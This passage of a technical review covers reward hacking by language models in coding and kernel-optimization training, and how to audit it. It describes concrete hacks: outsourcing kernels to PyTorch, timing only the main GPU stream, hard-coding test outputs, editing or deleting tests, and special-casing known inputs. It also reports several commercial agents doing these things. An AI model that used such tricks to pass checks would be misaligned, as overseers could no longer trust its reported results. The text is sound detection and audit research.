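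| Identity kernel | Lets PyTorch compute the answer, then copies it with a kernel | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| No-op kernel | Uses a kernel to add zeros or multiply by ones | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A strict ban on PyTorch operations would catch all six whenever PyTorch performs the main computation. But many tasks allow some library calls, so an audit needs several steps.

### List the allowed calls

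The audit begins with a list of allowed or banned library calls, because without one a reviewer cannot tell outsourcing from ordinary library use. Listing allowed calls is safer, since a list of banned calls covers only those its author thought of. A ban on `torch.nn`, for example, still lets the model outsource matrix multiplication to `torch.matmul`.

Researchers differ on how much library code a program may use. The prompt for Kevin allows `torch.nn` only for storing parameters, grouping components and setting initial values. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, require only that at least one custom kernel implement a complete operation or group of operations from the reference program. A program with its own activation function and a PyTorch convolution would satisfy this rule but earn no reward from Baronio and colleagues. Tam, Nguyen and colleagues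 use the rule to evaluate agents built on gpt-oss-120b and two GPT-6 models, none of them small, and do not use it in training.

The model can still outsource its work through the allowed library calls if the list is too permissive, but a list that is too strict rejects programs that use the library only to reserve memory or arrange data. Most specifications are not intended to forbid those uses.

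### Inspect the syntax tree

Python's `ast` module turns a program into a tree of imports, definitions and calls without running it. A checker that works on this tree ignores comments and can recognize a library imported under another name, so it avoids some of the mistakes of a text search.

Tehrani and colleagues use the tree to test whether the program can reach its kernel. They start from the class the evaluator calls and collect every name in it. They then look up the functions and classes with those names, collect the names in them, and continue until they find no new ones. If no custom kernel is on the list, the reward is zero. Tam and colleagues also inspect the tree for other violations, rejecting code that patches the timer, changes its inputs or starts background processes.

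This inspection cannot always determine which branch the program will take, so it misses ghost optimizations. It can also miss library calls that have no function name. For example, the expression `A @ B` runs PyTorch's matrix multiplication if A and B are PyTorch tensors (its arrays of numbers). CUDA code inside a Python program is even harder to inspect because Python treats it as a block of text, so any call it makes to cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix library, does not appear in the Python tree.

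These checks can also reject legitimate programs. A checker that bans library calls anywhere in the code will reject a program with a harmless fallback for computers without a GPU, even if the fallback never runs during the test. A checker that traces kernels by name will lose track of a kernel that the program picks from a table at run time, and may reject the program as a result.

### Trace what ran

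*DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) records every Triton kernel that a program launches as it runs, and marks the program as incorrect if it launches none in either of PyTorch's two modes, training and evaluation. It tests both modes because one model had defined a kernel for a normalization layer, never called it, and skipped the real computation in training mode, which was the default.

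The trace improves on an earlier rule used to train AutoTriton, another model that writes Triton code. Its developers gave zero reward to code without the line that declares a Triton kernel, so a model could satisfy the rule by declaring a kernel and never using it. When Liu and colleagues tested the released AutoTriton model, about 10% of its answers to Level 1 problems were still hacks.

A trace shows only what happened on the test inputs. To reveal outsourcing inside custom code, it also has to cover more than Triton, since a call to cuBLAS runs Nvidia's kernels, not ones the model wrote. A program can also pass by launching a kernel that does nothing useful.

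This check is most likely to wrongly fail solutions that need no custom kernel. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. Most of the multiplications in the full product involve zeros, so the trained model replaced it with element-by-element multiplication, which was 64 times faster. A program that did this with PyTorch's ordinary `*` operator would launch no Triton kernel and fail the trace. The specification has to state whether the task is to write a kernel or to make the program fast.

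### Test whether the output matters

A kernel can run without contributing to the program's final answer. Tehrani and colleagues rely on an LLM judge to detect this. A more direct test is to replace the kernel's result with random numbers and run the program again. If the answer stays the same, the program probably doesn't use the kernel's result.

Some legitimate programs would fail this test. Three Level 2 problems in KernelBench have an output that is always zero, or too close to zero to matter, because later operations cancel the earlier ones. Inserting random numbers in the middle of such a program may leave the answer unchanged even if the kernel did the required computation. Auditors should remove these problems, which a program can also pass by returning zeros.

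Identity and no-op kernels pass this test because the answer does go through them. Measuring how much of the work the custom code does can catch them. Liu and colleagues divide the time spent in the model's own kernels by the program's total GPU time. The ratio was 0.014% for a program that had replaced only a summation, and 86.15% for one that combined most operations into custom kernels but left a convolution to PyTorch. Liu and colleagues accept leaving the convolution to PyTorch because their models could not match Nvidia's highly tuned version.

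During training, they add the ratio to the reward, so a correct program receives a reward of 1 plus its speedup plus the ratio. They also drop every sample with a ratio below 0.3 from the update and keep those between 0.3 and 0.4 with a probability that rises from 0 to 1.

Running time is an imperfect measure of work because a faster kernel takes up a smaller share of it. Suppose an operation accounts for half of a program's running time and the model writes a kernel that does it ten times faster. The whole program then runs 1.8 times faster, but the kernel takes only 9% of the new running time, so the cutoff discards it. A slow kernel takes up a larger share. A program that does everything in custom kernels at half the reference speed earns 2.5, while one that replaces a trivial operation and runs at the reference speed earns about 2.0. The speedup term therefore does not always dominate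 and discourage inefficient code, contrary to what Liu and colleagues argue.

### False speed

A program can pass all these steps and still report a false speed. A GPU takes its work from queues called streams, and KernelBench's timer measured only the main one. During early training of CUDA-L1, Li and colleagues found that 82 of 250 generated programs had moved work to extra streams, so the timer stopped before the work was finished. The overall speedup therefore appeared to be 18-fold. The fix was to make the main stream wait for all the others before recording the end time.

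They also describe programs that reduced the batch size or other dimensions of the problem. Another program returned an object that postponed the calculation until the correctness check read the values, after the timer had stopped. To prevent this, the evaluator now requires an ordinary PyTorch tensor whose memory the program has already allocated. Some programs stored each result under the memory address of its input and returned it when a new input appeared at the same address. The stored result was usually wrong but occasionally close enough to pass.

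A program can also return an answer it never computed. KernelBench originally ran the reference program first, and the tested program could then receive the same memory with the correct output still in it. A kernel that filled in only part of the result would pass. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the tested program first. Tam and colleagues instead keep the reference output until the comparison is over, so the GPU cannot reassign its memory.

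Even an accurately timed speedup can be misleading if the reference program runs more slowly than it should. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual KernelBench comparison leaves off TF32, a faster mode for matrix multiplication on recent Nvidia GPUs. A generated program can turn TF32 on, hand the multiplication to cuBLAS and appear much faster than PyTorch. When the reference program also used TF32, GPT-5.5's speedup on Level 2 problems fell from 1.67 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. This change removes much of the reward for outsourcing but does not detect it.

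### Special cases for known inputs

Zhang and colleagues also found programs that skipped the computation by exploiting the test data. KernelBench draws its standard inputs from numbers between 0 and 1. One of its problems is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that checked whether the input had the same shape as the test input and, if it did, returned it unchanged. The output was correct because the test input contained no negative numbers, and the measured speedup was 374 times. The program ran a proper kernel for any other shape, so a test that changed only the shape would have missed the hack.

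Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the shape fixed and change the values. They run each program on the original inputs, then with those inputs multiplied by 3, multiplied by 0.01, and with their signs reversed. Reversing the signs exposed the most failures. These tests changed the result on 14% of problems, but that figure is not a hack rate, since an honest program can also fail on very large or very small numbers.

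They then asked two LLM judges to review the 453 programs that still ran faster than PyTorch, and both flagged the same six as hacks. Manual review found that two of the six were legitimate. Their loop lengths were fixed to suit the declared input shape, which is ordinary practice in CUDA programming. Under Tam and colleagues' rule, a program may rely on the declared shapes, number formats and type of GPU, but not on particular input values, memory addresses, random seeds or the number of times it has run. All seven models in the KernelBench-Verified study were frontier models, so the study does not show how often small models write such special cases.

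### What the runtime check does to training

Liu and colleagues trained a small model with and without a runtime trace that checks for outsourcing, keeping the other settings the same. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on about 8,000 kernel-writing sessions by GPT-5, then trained it with a variant of GRPO that compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. Each problem had 16 rollouts, and the model had up to three turns to improve its program. They applied the trace to both models at evaluation, so hacks could not raise either score.

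The score was the share of Level 2 answers that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch. It stopped improving after about 50 steps without the trace, but kept rising and finished higher when the trace was used. This suggests that hacking had displaced useful learning in the unchecked run. Liu and colleagues do not report that run's hack rate, however, so the comparison shows that the check improved the model's kernels but not how much outsourcing it prevented. Each result also appears to come from a single run.

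On Level 2 problems, the reported hack rate for a 14-billion-parameter model trained with the check fell from about 20% at the start of reinforcement learning to about 3%, presumably as a share of all answers. On Level 1 it was 1.7%, compared with AutoTriton's 10%, though the two models differ in much more than the check. The 14-billion-parameter model was not also trained without the check, so some of the fall may have come from its growing ability to write working kernels.

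The 3% also excludes any hack the trace cannot detect. In the eight-billion-parameter run with the trace, the share of answers at least as fast as PyTorch kept growing, but the share at least 1.2 times as fast levelled off after about 100 steps. The model had learned to write a real kernel for a trivial operation and leave the rest to PyTorch. Liu and colleagues call this "lazy optimization" rather than reward hacking, since their task allows some PyTorch calls. Under the rules for Kevin, the same programs would have earned no reward. The share of faster programs rose substantially only after Liu and colleagues began to reward and select programs by the fraction of running time spent in the model's own kernels.

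## Auditing a trained model for test manipulation

Liu and colleagues did not report a hack rate for the model they trained without their runtime check. Measuring that rate requires auditing the model after training. The auditor takes a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) and estimates how often the model hacks on problems it has not seen.

For test manipulation, the audit has six steps:

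1. Choose held-out problems and prepare two versions of each, one with the loophole and one in which the model cannot affect the tests.
2. Sample several answers to each problem, using the same settings for every model.
3. Run each solution against a protected copy of the full test suite.
4. Check whether the answer changed or replaced any evaluation code.
5. Read the answers that these checks leave unclear, or give them to an LLM judge.
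6. Repeat all of this for the base model and for a model trained on the same problems without the loophole.

Restoring the original test file is not enough to protect the tests, because a program can also exit early or return an object that compares equal to any value, as in the experiments of Golechha and colleagues. The auditor should therefore require a result from every test and convert the program's output to plain values before comparing it.

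The base model shows how much hacking there was before training, which can be a lot. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 coding sessions from Qwen3-8B, each with up to three attempts at a competition problem, and labelled about 20% of them as attempted hacks. On LeetCode, the figure for untrained Qwen3-4B was only 0.09%. The model trained without the loophole shows whether the loophole caused any increase, since reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour in other ways.

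An audit also has to measure how well the model does the task, because the reward can rise while the model gets worse. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct earned reward only for putting its answers to school mathematics problems inside tags. Over 100 training steps, the share of answers in the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while the share with the right number fell from 0.228 to 0.025. This result comes from a single run of a very small model.

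Even an accuracy score can be misleading if it depends on the answer's format. Among 500 answers to the same kind of problem, 140 were correct, but a script that accepted only tagged numbers counted just 44 of them. A model that had only learned to use the tags would seem, by that script, to have improved at mathematics.

### Looking for edits

If a hack has to change a file, the auditor can find it by comparing the returned files with the originals. Khalifa and colleagues point out that this catches every hack in Countdown-Code, because each one has to alter the puzzle or its checker. When Qwen3-8B could edit the tests in Jiang and colleagues' environment, 98.2% of its attempted hacks on the held-out problems involved editing them.

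Some edits to test files do not help the model pass. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard competition problems from LiveCodeBench and left the test files where the agents could edit them. Google's Gemini CLI deleted the tests on five problems, but only after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. It also edited the test script once, although its solution passed the original script too. Gabor and colleagues still counted that edit as a hack, partly because it removed the time limit. A file comparison flags all six cases, but it misses programs that hard-code the expected outputs, which were far more common in this study than edited tests.

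### Why failing hidden tests does not prove a hack

Hidden tests can catch hard-coding because a program that just stores the visible answers will usually fail on new inputs. Gabor and colleagues held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten, without telling the agents. Across the three agents, 14 programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Human reviewers classed only seven of these as hacks. Three were correct but too slow for a large input, and one missed an edge case. The other three were partial heuristics, such as trying every possibility for small inputs and printing 0 for large ones.

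Khalifa and colleagues give an example of an honest failure by Qwen3-8B. The problem gives an array whose elements can be rearranged and reduced. The final array must start with 1 and never rise by more than 1 from one element to the next, and the task is to find the largest element it can contain. The model's program sorted the array and lowered any element that was too large, but did not set the first element to 1. It passed all three visible tests because each of those arrays already contained a 1.

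On another problem, the same model wrote a function that returned 6 for [1, 2, 3] and 14 for [1, 4, 9], the two visible test inputs, and 0 for everything else. Test results alone cannot distinguish this hack from the honest mistake in the array program.

Hacks can also pass the hidden tests. Jiang and colleagues found 150 sessions in which Qwen3-8B attempted a hack and its program still passed all 12 hidden tests. Library outsourcing usually passes too, so detecting it requires import checks. Some attempted hacks fail even the visible tests. Anthropic's Claude Code tried to hard-code answers to three well-specified problems in EvilGenie, but it covered only a few of the tests, and most of these programs failed.

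Gabor and colleagues reported nine problems separately because the tests contradicted the problem description or rejected valid answers. One test accepted only the pair (20250126, 1), although any positive whole number could have replaced 20250126. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers to four of these nine problems, compared with one of the other 145. An auditor who leaves such problems in the sample will find more hacking, much of it caused by the faulty tests.

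### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

Auditors can also deliberately use contradictory tests, so that any answer that passes must have broken the instructions. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered 103 LiveCodeBench problems and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug fixes in real software projects. One version changed the expected output of a single test, for instance from 2 to 3. Another kept the correct test and added one that contradicted it. The prompt told the model to follow the description and leave the tests alone. The pass rate therefore measures how often the model hacks, without anyone having to judge individual answers.

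The experiments used leading models, not small ones. When one expected output was changed, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems. The wording of the prompt had an even larger effect. On LiveCodeBench problems with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 cheated more than 85% of the time under the two loosest prompts. Under the strictest prompt, which told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. An audit that uses a single prompt could therefore be badly wrong about how the model behaves under another.

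Gabor and colleagues object that programmers often should correct a wrong test, and that doing so counts as misbehaviour here only because the prompt forbids it. They also consider hacking on solvable problems more worrying. The method misses attempted hacks that fail, and it may not reveal when a model would cheat in ordinary work. Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on impossible versions of easier tasks, whereas small models in the LeetCode experiments hacked more when the honest task was hard. The results may differ because no task in ImpossibleBench can be passed honestly, so difficulty affects only how hard it is to cheat.

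Impossible tasks could still work well for auditing a small model that has learned to replace its grader. An audit with these tasks would count answers that solve the problem but still overwrite run_tests(), which the ordinary hack rate excludes. Khursheed and colleagues used such tasks to measure hacking in gpt-oss-20b.

Another approach plants an exploit in a task that remains solvable, then records whether the model uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* did this for games, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) extends it to 89 coding tasks in a computer terminal. A program can reliably detect the planted hack, but it will not detect any others.

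### Testing the same answer on an equivalent task

A hidden test can be harder than the visible ones, so honest programs sometimes fail it. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) instead check each answer on a second task that differs from the original only in its names. Each task describes some trains, and the model must give a logical rule that picks out the eastbound ones. A good answer might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. The shortcut is to list the eastbound trains by name. Both answers pass if the only check is whether each train gets the right label.

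Helff and colleagues then rename the trains and cars and recheck the model's original answer. The rule about red cars still works, but the list of trains fails because it uses the old names. An answer that passes the original check but fails after the renaming counts as a shortcut.

OpenAI's GPT-5 nano took shortcuts on 368 of 1,000 tasks. On the hardest 250, it took 184 shortcuts and found a real rule only 3% of the time. The full GPT-5 took four shortcuts in all. One of them looked like a general rule but was a list of particular cars joined by "or".

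Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in eight models that, as far as they know, had no RLVR training, and they conclude that RLVR causes the shortcuts. The comparison only partly supports this conclusion, because three of the eight set-ups they class as RLVR-trained also showed no shortcuts, and the researchers had to guess how OpenAI trained its models.

Helff and colleagues' training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, changing only the check that set the reward. With the original check, the reward and the score on renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the score on renamed tasks levelled off, and the two ended about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. When the renamed check set the reward, the gap stayed near zero. They seem to have run each version once,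 so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

The same idea could distinguish a bug from hard-coding in ordinary programs. In the array problem, reordering [3, 2, 1] as [2, 3, 1] does not change the right answer. Qwen3-8B's faulty program would still pass because it sorts the array first, while a program that had stored the answer for [3, 2, 1] would fail. But this kind of test catches only shortcuts that depend on what the auditor changes. For example, a wrong rule that fits every train would pass both of Helff and colleagues' checks.

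### How far to trust an LLM judge

When these checks leave a case unclear, someone has to read the code. Gabor and colleagues gave several LLM judges the problem and the final program, and asked whether the program was a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. On Codex's and Claude Code's answers to the well-specified problems, GPT-4.1 made no mistakes and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. Gabor and colleagues conclude that judges are highly effective in clear cases and that hidden tests add little.

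That conclusion rests on only four hacks among those answers. A judge that misses one hack in five would still catch all four about 41% of the time. Human reviewers also concentrated on answers that a judge or an automatic check had flagged, so a hack that none of these flagged would probably have counted as honest.

A judge should also see the tests. On the problems with faulty tests, GPT-5 missed two hacks in which the program had been fitted to an incorrect test, because the code looked like an ordinary mistake without that test. Jiang and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-5.4, the original and final tests, a comparison of their syntax trees, the final program and its results. The judge's labels agreed well with those of a second model (a Cohen's kappa of 0.90) and with those of human reviewers who had some help from an LLM (0.94, on 305 sessions). Jiang and colleagues used the labels to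 train a probe. Their initial screening did not send every session to the judge, and they found 8,413 more attempted hacks when they widened it, about a quarter of the final total.

GPT-5 nano, the judge that Khalifa and colleagues used, agreed less closely with human labels, with a kappa of 0.60 to 0.81. Percentage agreement can be misleading when hacks are rare, because a judge that calls every answer honest will agree with humans nearly all the time but have a kappa of zero. For the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on LeetCode, the judge and humans agreed on 96% of answers, but kappa was only 0.60.

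Judges do worse on longer and more complicated work. Zhong and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 as judges on transcripts in which a model had passed an impossible task, so every transcript contained a known hack. The judges caught 86–89% of hacks on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 had written code that preferred an outdated setting because the altered test required it, and the judge accepted its explanation that this was for backward compatibility.

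*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) covers a wider range of hacks. Its benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 transcripts of users working with coding agents, each with about 26 messages. Of these, 249 contain no hacks, and the rest contain hacks from 54 categories, such as altered tests, longer time limits and leaked information. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts and three software engineers checked them, so the hacks are imitations and may differ from those a model learns through reinforcement learning.

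The best judge, GPT-5.2, had an average F1 score of 45% when it read one transcript at a time and 63% when it compared several. Both missed hacks and false alarms lower this score. Claude Opus 4.5 never raised a false alarm on single transcripts but missed most of the hacks. Judges were much better at identifying altered tests than hacks that depended on the context, such as misuse of a tool. They often excused a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted it or the agent had openly admitted it. The three best judges agreed with one another about 91% of the time, but none scored above 63%, so agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right.

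Deshpande and colleagues also found that judges identified hacks more accurately when more of the transcripts in a group were honest. This is a problem for audits of small models that hack in most of their answers. The auditor could add answers from the model trained without the loophole to each group, although nobody seems to have tested this.

### Hacks as a share of what?

After labeling every answer, the auditor has to choose a denominator for the hack rate. Khalifa and colleagues count only the answers that pass the visible tests. They argue that otherwise a model that fails every test would have a hack rate of zero and look safe, when it may only be incompetent. In EvilGenie, 4.2% of Claude Code's answers to well-specified problems passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. As a share of only the answers that passed the visible tests, the figure was 8.7%.

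The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. Suppose a base model passes on 20 of 1,000 answers and 10 of those are hacks, while the trained model passes on 600 and 150 are hacks. Hacking has fallen from 50% to 25% of passing answers but risen from 1% to 15% of all answers, because the trained model is better at the task and also produces far more hacks.

Khalifa et al. regard answers that fail the visible tests as uninformative about hacking. Gabor et al. and Jiang et al. disagree, because a failed attempt to cheat is still an attempt. For an audit, it seems best to report attempted hacks as a share of all answers, successful hacks as a share of passing answers, and the raw counts.

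The definition of a hack can affect the hack rate as much as the choice of denominator. Claude Code hard-coded answers to about 2% of the well-specified problems and wrote heuristics for another 21%, so its hack rate is about 2% or 23%, depending on whether heuristics count as hacks.

### How many answers to sample

An audit that finds no hacks can only put an upper limit on the hack rate. If a model hacks with probability p on each answer, and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing no hacks in n answers is

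(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model hacks the tests in 1% of its outputs, the probability of finding no hacks in 300 independent outputs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Higher rates make a clean sample even less likely, so a clean sample of 300 shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For a clean sample of n outputs, the limit is roughly 3/n.

A rate below 1% can still matter if the model will be trained further. Qwen3-4B initially tried to manipulate tests in only 0.09% of its answers, but reinforcement learning made the behavior habitual. At that initial rate, a sample of 300 answers would contain no attempts about three times in four, and an auditor would need about 3,300 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

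Repeated answers to the same problem are not independent, because a model may hack on some problems every time and on others never. If 300 answers come from ten attempts at each of 30 problems, and the model always does the same thing on a given problem, the audit has only 30 independent observations and the upper limit is about 9.5%, not 1%. Most cases fall between these extremes. A common correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per problem and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the 300 answers count as about 81 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 3.6%.

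Adding problems to an audit is usually better than adding answers to the same problems. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes an audit with five answers to each of 163 held-out problems. If such an audit found no hacks, the upper limit on the hacking rate would be between 0.4% and 1.8%, depending on how similar the answers to each problem were. When an audit finds hacks, the auditor can estimate the uncertainty in the rate by repeatedly resampling whole problems, as Jiang and colleagues do when they evaluate their detectors.

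These limits assume that every label is correct, and labeling errors matter most when hacks are rare. Across all EvilGenie problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 1% of honest answers and missed about 17% of hacks. If a model hacked in 10 of 1,000 answers, a judge with those error rates would catch about eight of the hacks and also flag about ten honest answers. More than half of its flags would be wrong, so a person would have to read every flagged answer before reporting a rate.

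## Auditing tasks and data before training

Before training, developers can find some causes of reward hacking by trying to cheat the tests themselves, checking the fine-tuning data and sampling the model's answers. Auditing the model after training can also reveal hacks, but by then the training has been paid for.

### Finding wrong patches that pass

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) audits 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each task comes with tests and a reference patch, the fix that the software project adopted. Rajan calls a task hackable if its tests accept a patch that behaves differently from the reference patch.

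Claude Sonnet 4 acted as the attacker. Given the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, it proposed up to three patches per task meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan ran 127 of these patches in the tasks' own software environments, and 25 patches, spread across 14 tasks, passed.

Some of the patches that passed were correct because the attacker had reproduced the reference patch, so Rajan first compared each patch's changed lines with the reference. For patches that differed, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. The script ran twice with the reference patch, to exclude inputs whose results varied between runs, and once with each candidate. Three of the 14 tasks accepted only the reference fix, which left 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%. One exploit searched the running functions for the names of two test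 functions and changed the program's behaviour only when it found one of them.

The rate depends heavily on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found exploits for about 58% of the tasks, averaged over three runs, and for 32% when Rajan hid the reference patch from it. In the runs without the reference patch, about 31% of its passing patches were the reference fix, so an auditor who didn't compare the two would have counted many correct patches as exploits. These conditions don't closely match the training of a small model, which never sees the reference patch and writes worse code than Claude but gets thousands of attempts.

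A patch can also differ from the reference and still be a valid fix. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions lowers the rate to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and about 22% for Sonnet 5.5.

When the answer is a set of numbers instead of a patch, an auditor can corrupt a correct answer and check whether the grader rejects it. Rajan did this for 40 scientific tasks, with changes such as rescaling the reference outputs, adding noise and shuffling rows. Five graders accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value of each table, so it accepted a table whose other entries were not numbers. Language models that attacked the same tasks had exploited none of these five graders.

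Tests can also reject correct answers, so every rollout may fail and the model then learns nothing from the task under GRPO. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using LLM judges to check whether tasks that no rollout had solved were hard, underspecified or broken. It also describes removing later commits from the project histories, since a model could have copied the fix from them.

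### Repairing a test and checking the repair

One way to repair a hackable task is to add a test that passes on the reference patch and fails on the exploit. Rajan had Sonnet 4 write such tests for 11 tasks and ran each test on the reference patch first. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. One test that Rajan examined asserted that a Django function decodes HTML symbols, when it is meant to encode them. In training, a test like this would give correct answers no reward and could reward only answers that reproduce its mistake.

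Rajan then had an LLM judge decide whether each test blocked its exploit, and ran the tests on both patches to check the verdicts. Over four versions of the procedure, the judge approved 92 pairs of test and exploit, and execution could settle 61 of them:

| What happened when Rajan ran the test | Approved pairs |
|---|---|
| Passed on the reference patch and failed on the exploit, as required | 31 |
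| Failed on the reference patch | 14 |
| Passed on both patches, so it blocked nothing | 16 |

The judge was therefore wrong about half the time. Discarding tests that failed on the reference patch, and showing the judge only the rest, helped, but 16 of the remaining 42 approvals were still wrong. In the run without this first check, the judge's verdicts implied that seven of eight hackable tasks had a complete repair, but execution confirmed only one.

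A judge has to predict a test's result from its text, but the result can depend on an import path, a default value or a database setting in one version of a large project. Running the test shows the result directly. Taking a majority vote of three verdicts from the same model did not clearly help the judge. With the vote, 8 of 15 decidable approvals were right, compared with 9 of 11 with a single verdict, though these numbers are too small to rank the two methods.

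The scripts used in an audit can also introduce errors. One of Rajan's scripts applied whatever parts of a patch would fit, dropped the rest and ran the tests without an error message. Another read the exploits from a file that a later run had overwritten, so 19 of 20 repairs targeted the wrong code. Rajan recommends that a script stop if a patch does not apply in full, and that auditors count a skipped or crashed check as a failure.

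With these checks, LLM-written tests are useful. Rajan later obtained a working test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in a published training set.

### Wrong fixes in published training data

That training set contains 5,016 coding sessions from the SWE-smith project, whose developers used them to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model. They kept each session because its patch passed the task's tests. Rajan excluded patches whose text was identical to the reference fix, then ran 873 of the others alongside their reference fixes. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case that the bug report describes.

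This figure is an upper limit on the share of wrong fixes that the scripts exposed, since some differences do not matter. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 patches and classed 60 as wrong, or 6.9% of the 873. It considered most of the others harmless, for example because they returned the same items in another order. With a second model's review, the estimate ranges from 6.4% to 10.5%, and no person checked the labels. One of the wrong patches detected the random seeds that the tests used and returned answers from a stored table.

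Using a judge is easier to justify here than in test repair. Running the code had already shown that each patch behaved differently, so the judge only had to decide whether the difference violated the bug report, which execution cannot determine. The judge could clear a flagged patch but could not flag new ones.

The problem varies between datasets. In a sample of 384 rewarded answers from Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces, Rajan found nine wrong fixes, or 2.3%.

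### Whether weak tests harm training

A high rate of hackable tasks does not show how much damage they will do. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct and 250 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. One group of models trained on the original tests, about three per problem, and another on roughly a hundred automatically generated tests per problem. Each group used five seeds and 400 steps of GRPO.

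Before training, Zhang sampled 16 answers to each problem from the base model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count predicted well which problems would reward such answers during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 means identical rankings. An audit like this needs only 4,000 answers.

However, the weak tests did little measurable harm. On new problems, the models trained with the larger test set scored only 0.20 percentage points higher, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. The share of wrongly rewarded answers did not grow from the first training steps onward. Zhang also audited the 2,821 rewarded answers that had failed the larger test set and confirmed only about 48% as wrong, so the larger set was also an imperfect reference.

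The wrong MBPP programs were ordinary mistakes, and a mistake on one problem seldom helps with the next. Replacing run_tests() on LeetCode, however, is an exploit the model can reuse across problems. An auditor should therefore give more weight to a reusable exploit than to a larger number of unrelated gaps in the tests.

### Estimating the chance of a rare hack

Even if the tests contain a reusable exploit, the model may not find it. Sampling the base model shows whether it already does, but training can amplify an exploit that is rare at first. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a particular word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories before training and in half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half.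 "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when training stopped at step 100. The lowest starting rates are very uncertain, because the percentages are consistent with a sample of 640 stories, in which "Tuesday" would have appeared once.

In a separate set of writing tasks, the rewarded word spread faster when the official task was almost impossible or already solved than when the model could still improve at it. An auditor can look for both extremes of difficulty by measuring how often the base model solves each task. The speeds would not carry over to code, though, because a working exploit is much harder to produce than a rewarded word.

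Some exploits are too rare to find by ordinary sampling. EleutherAI tried to estimate their probability with importance sampling, which means sampling the rare event more often than it naturally occurs and then correcting for this. The researchers gave gpt-oss-20b the opening words of a line of reasoning that might lead to a hack, let it finish, and weighted each hack by

p(opening) / q(opening)

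Here p is the probability that the model would have written the opening itself, and q is the probability that the source that supplied the opening would write it. If p is one in a million and q is one in a hundred, a hack that follows counts as 0.0001 of a hack.

The openings have to be natural for the model, or p becomes extremely small. To produce such openings, EleutherAI used a method it calls reasoning interpolation, fine-tuning a copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning. When this copy reasoned before answering, it often steered toward an exploit while writing in a style close to the original model's. At the first checkpoint, 100-word openings from the copy led to hacks 18.6% of the time, compared with 0.9% for openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

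The researchers tested the estimates on a model learning exploits by supervised fine-tuning, which gave a more predictable learning curve than reinforcement learning. They compared the estimates with hack rates measured by direct sampling.

| Checkpoint | Estimated hack rate | Measured hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

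The early estimates were too low by a factor of roughly 100 to 100,000, and some later ones were impossible because they exceeded 100%. The method assumed that a model reasons about cheating before it cheats. But at checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the hacks followed reasoning that contained no words such as "exploit" or "bypass". Most early hacks looked accidental, and the supplied openings missed them. A low estimate therefore cannot show that a training run is safe.

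The trend in the estimates over the first few checkpoints did better. It perfectly separated the cases in which a type of exploit later exceeded a 10% hack rate from those in which it did not. But there were only 16 cases, and eight of the ten negative ones came from models that had not trained on exploits at all, which EleutherAI acknowledges made the task too easy. The method also needs examples of each exploit and some checkpoints from the run, so at best it gives an early warning once training has begun.

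### Simulating a run before paying for it

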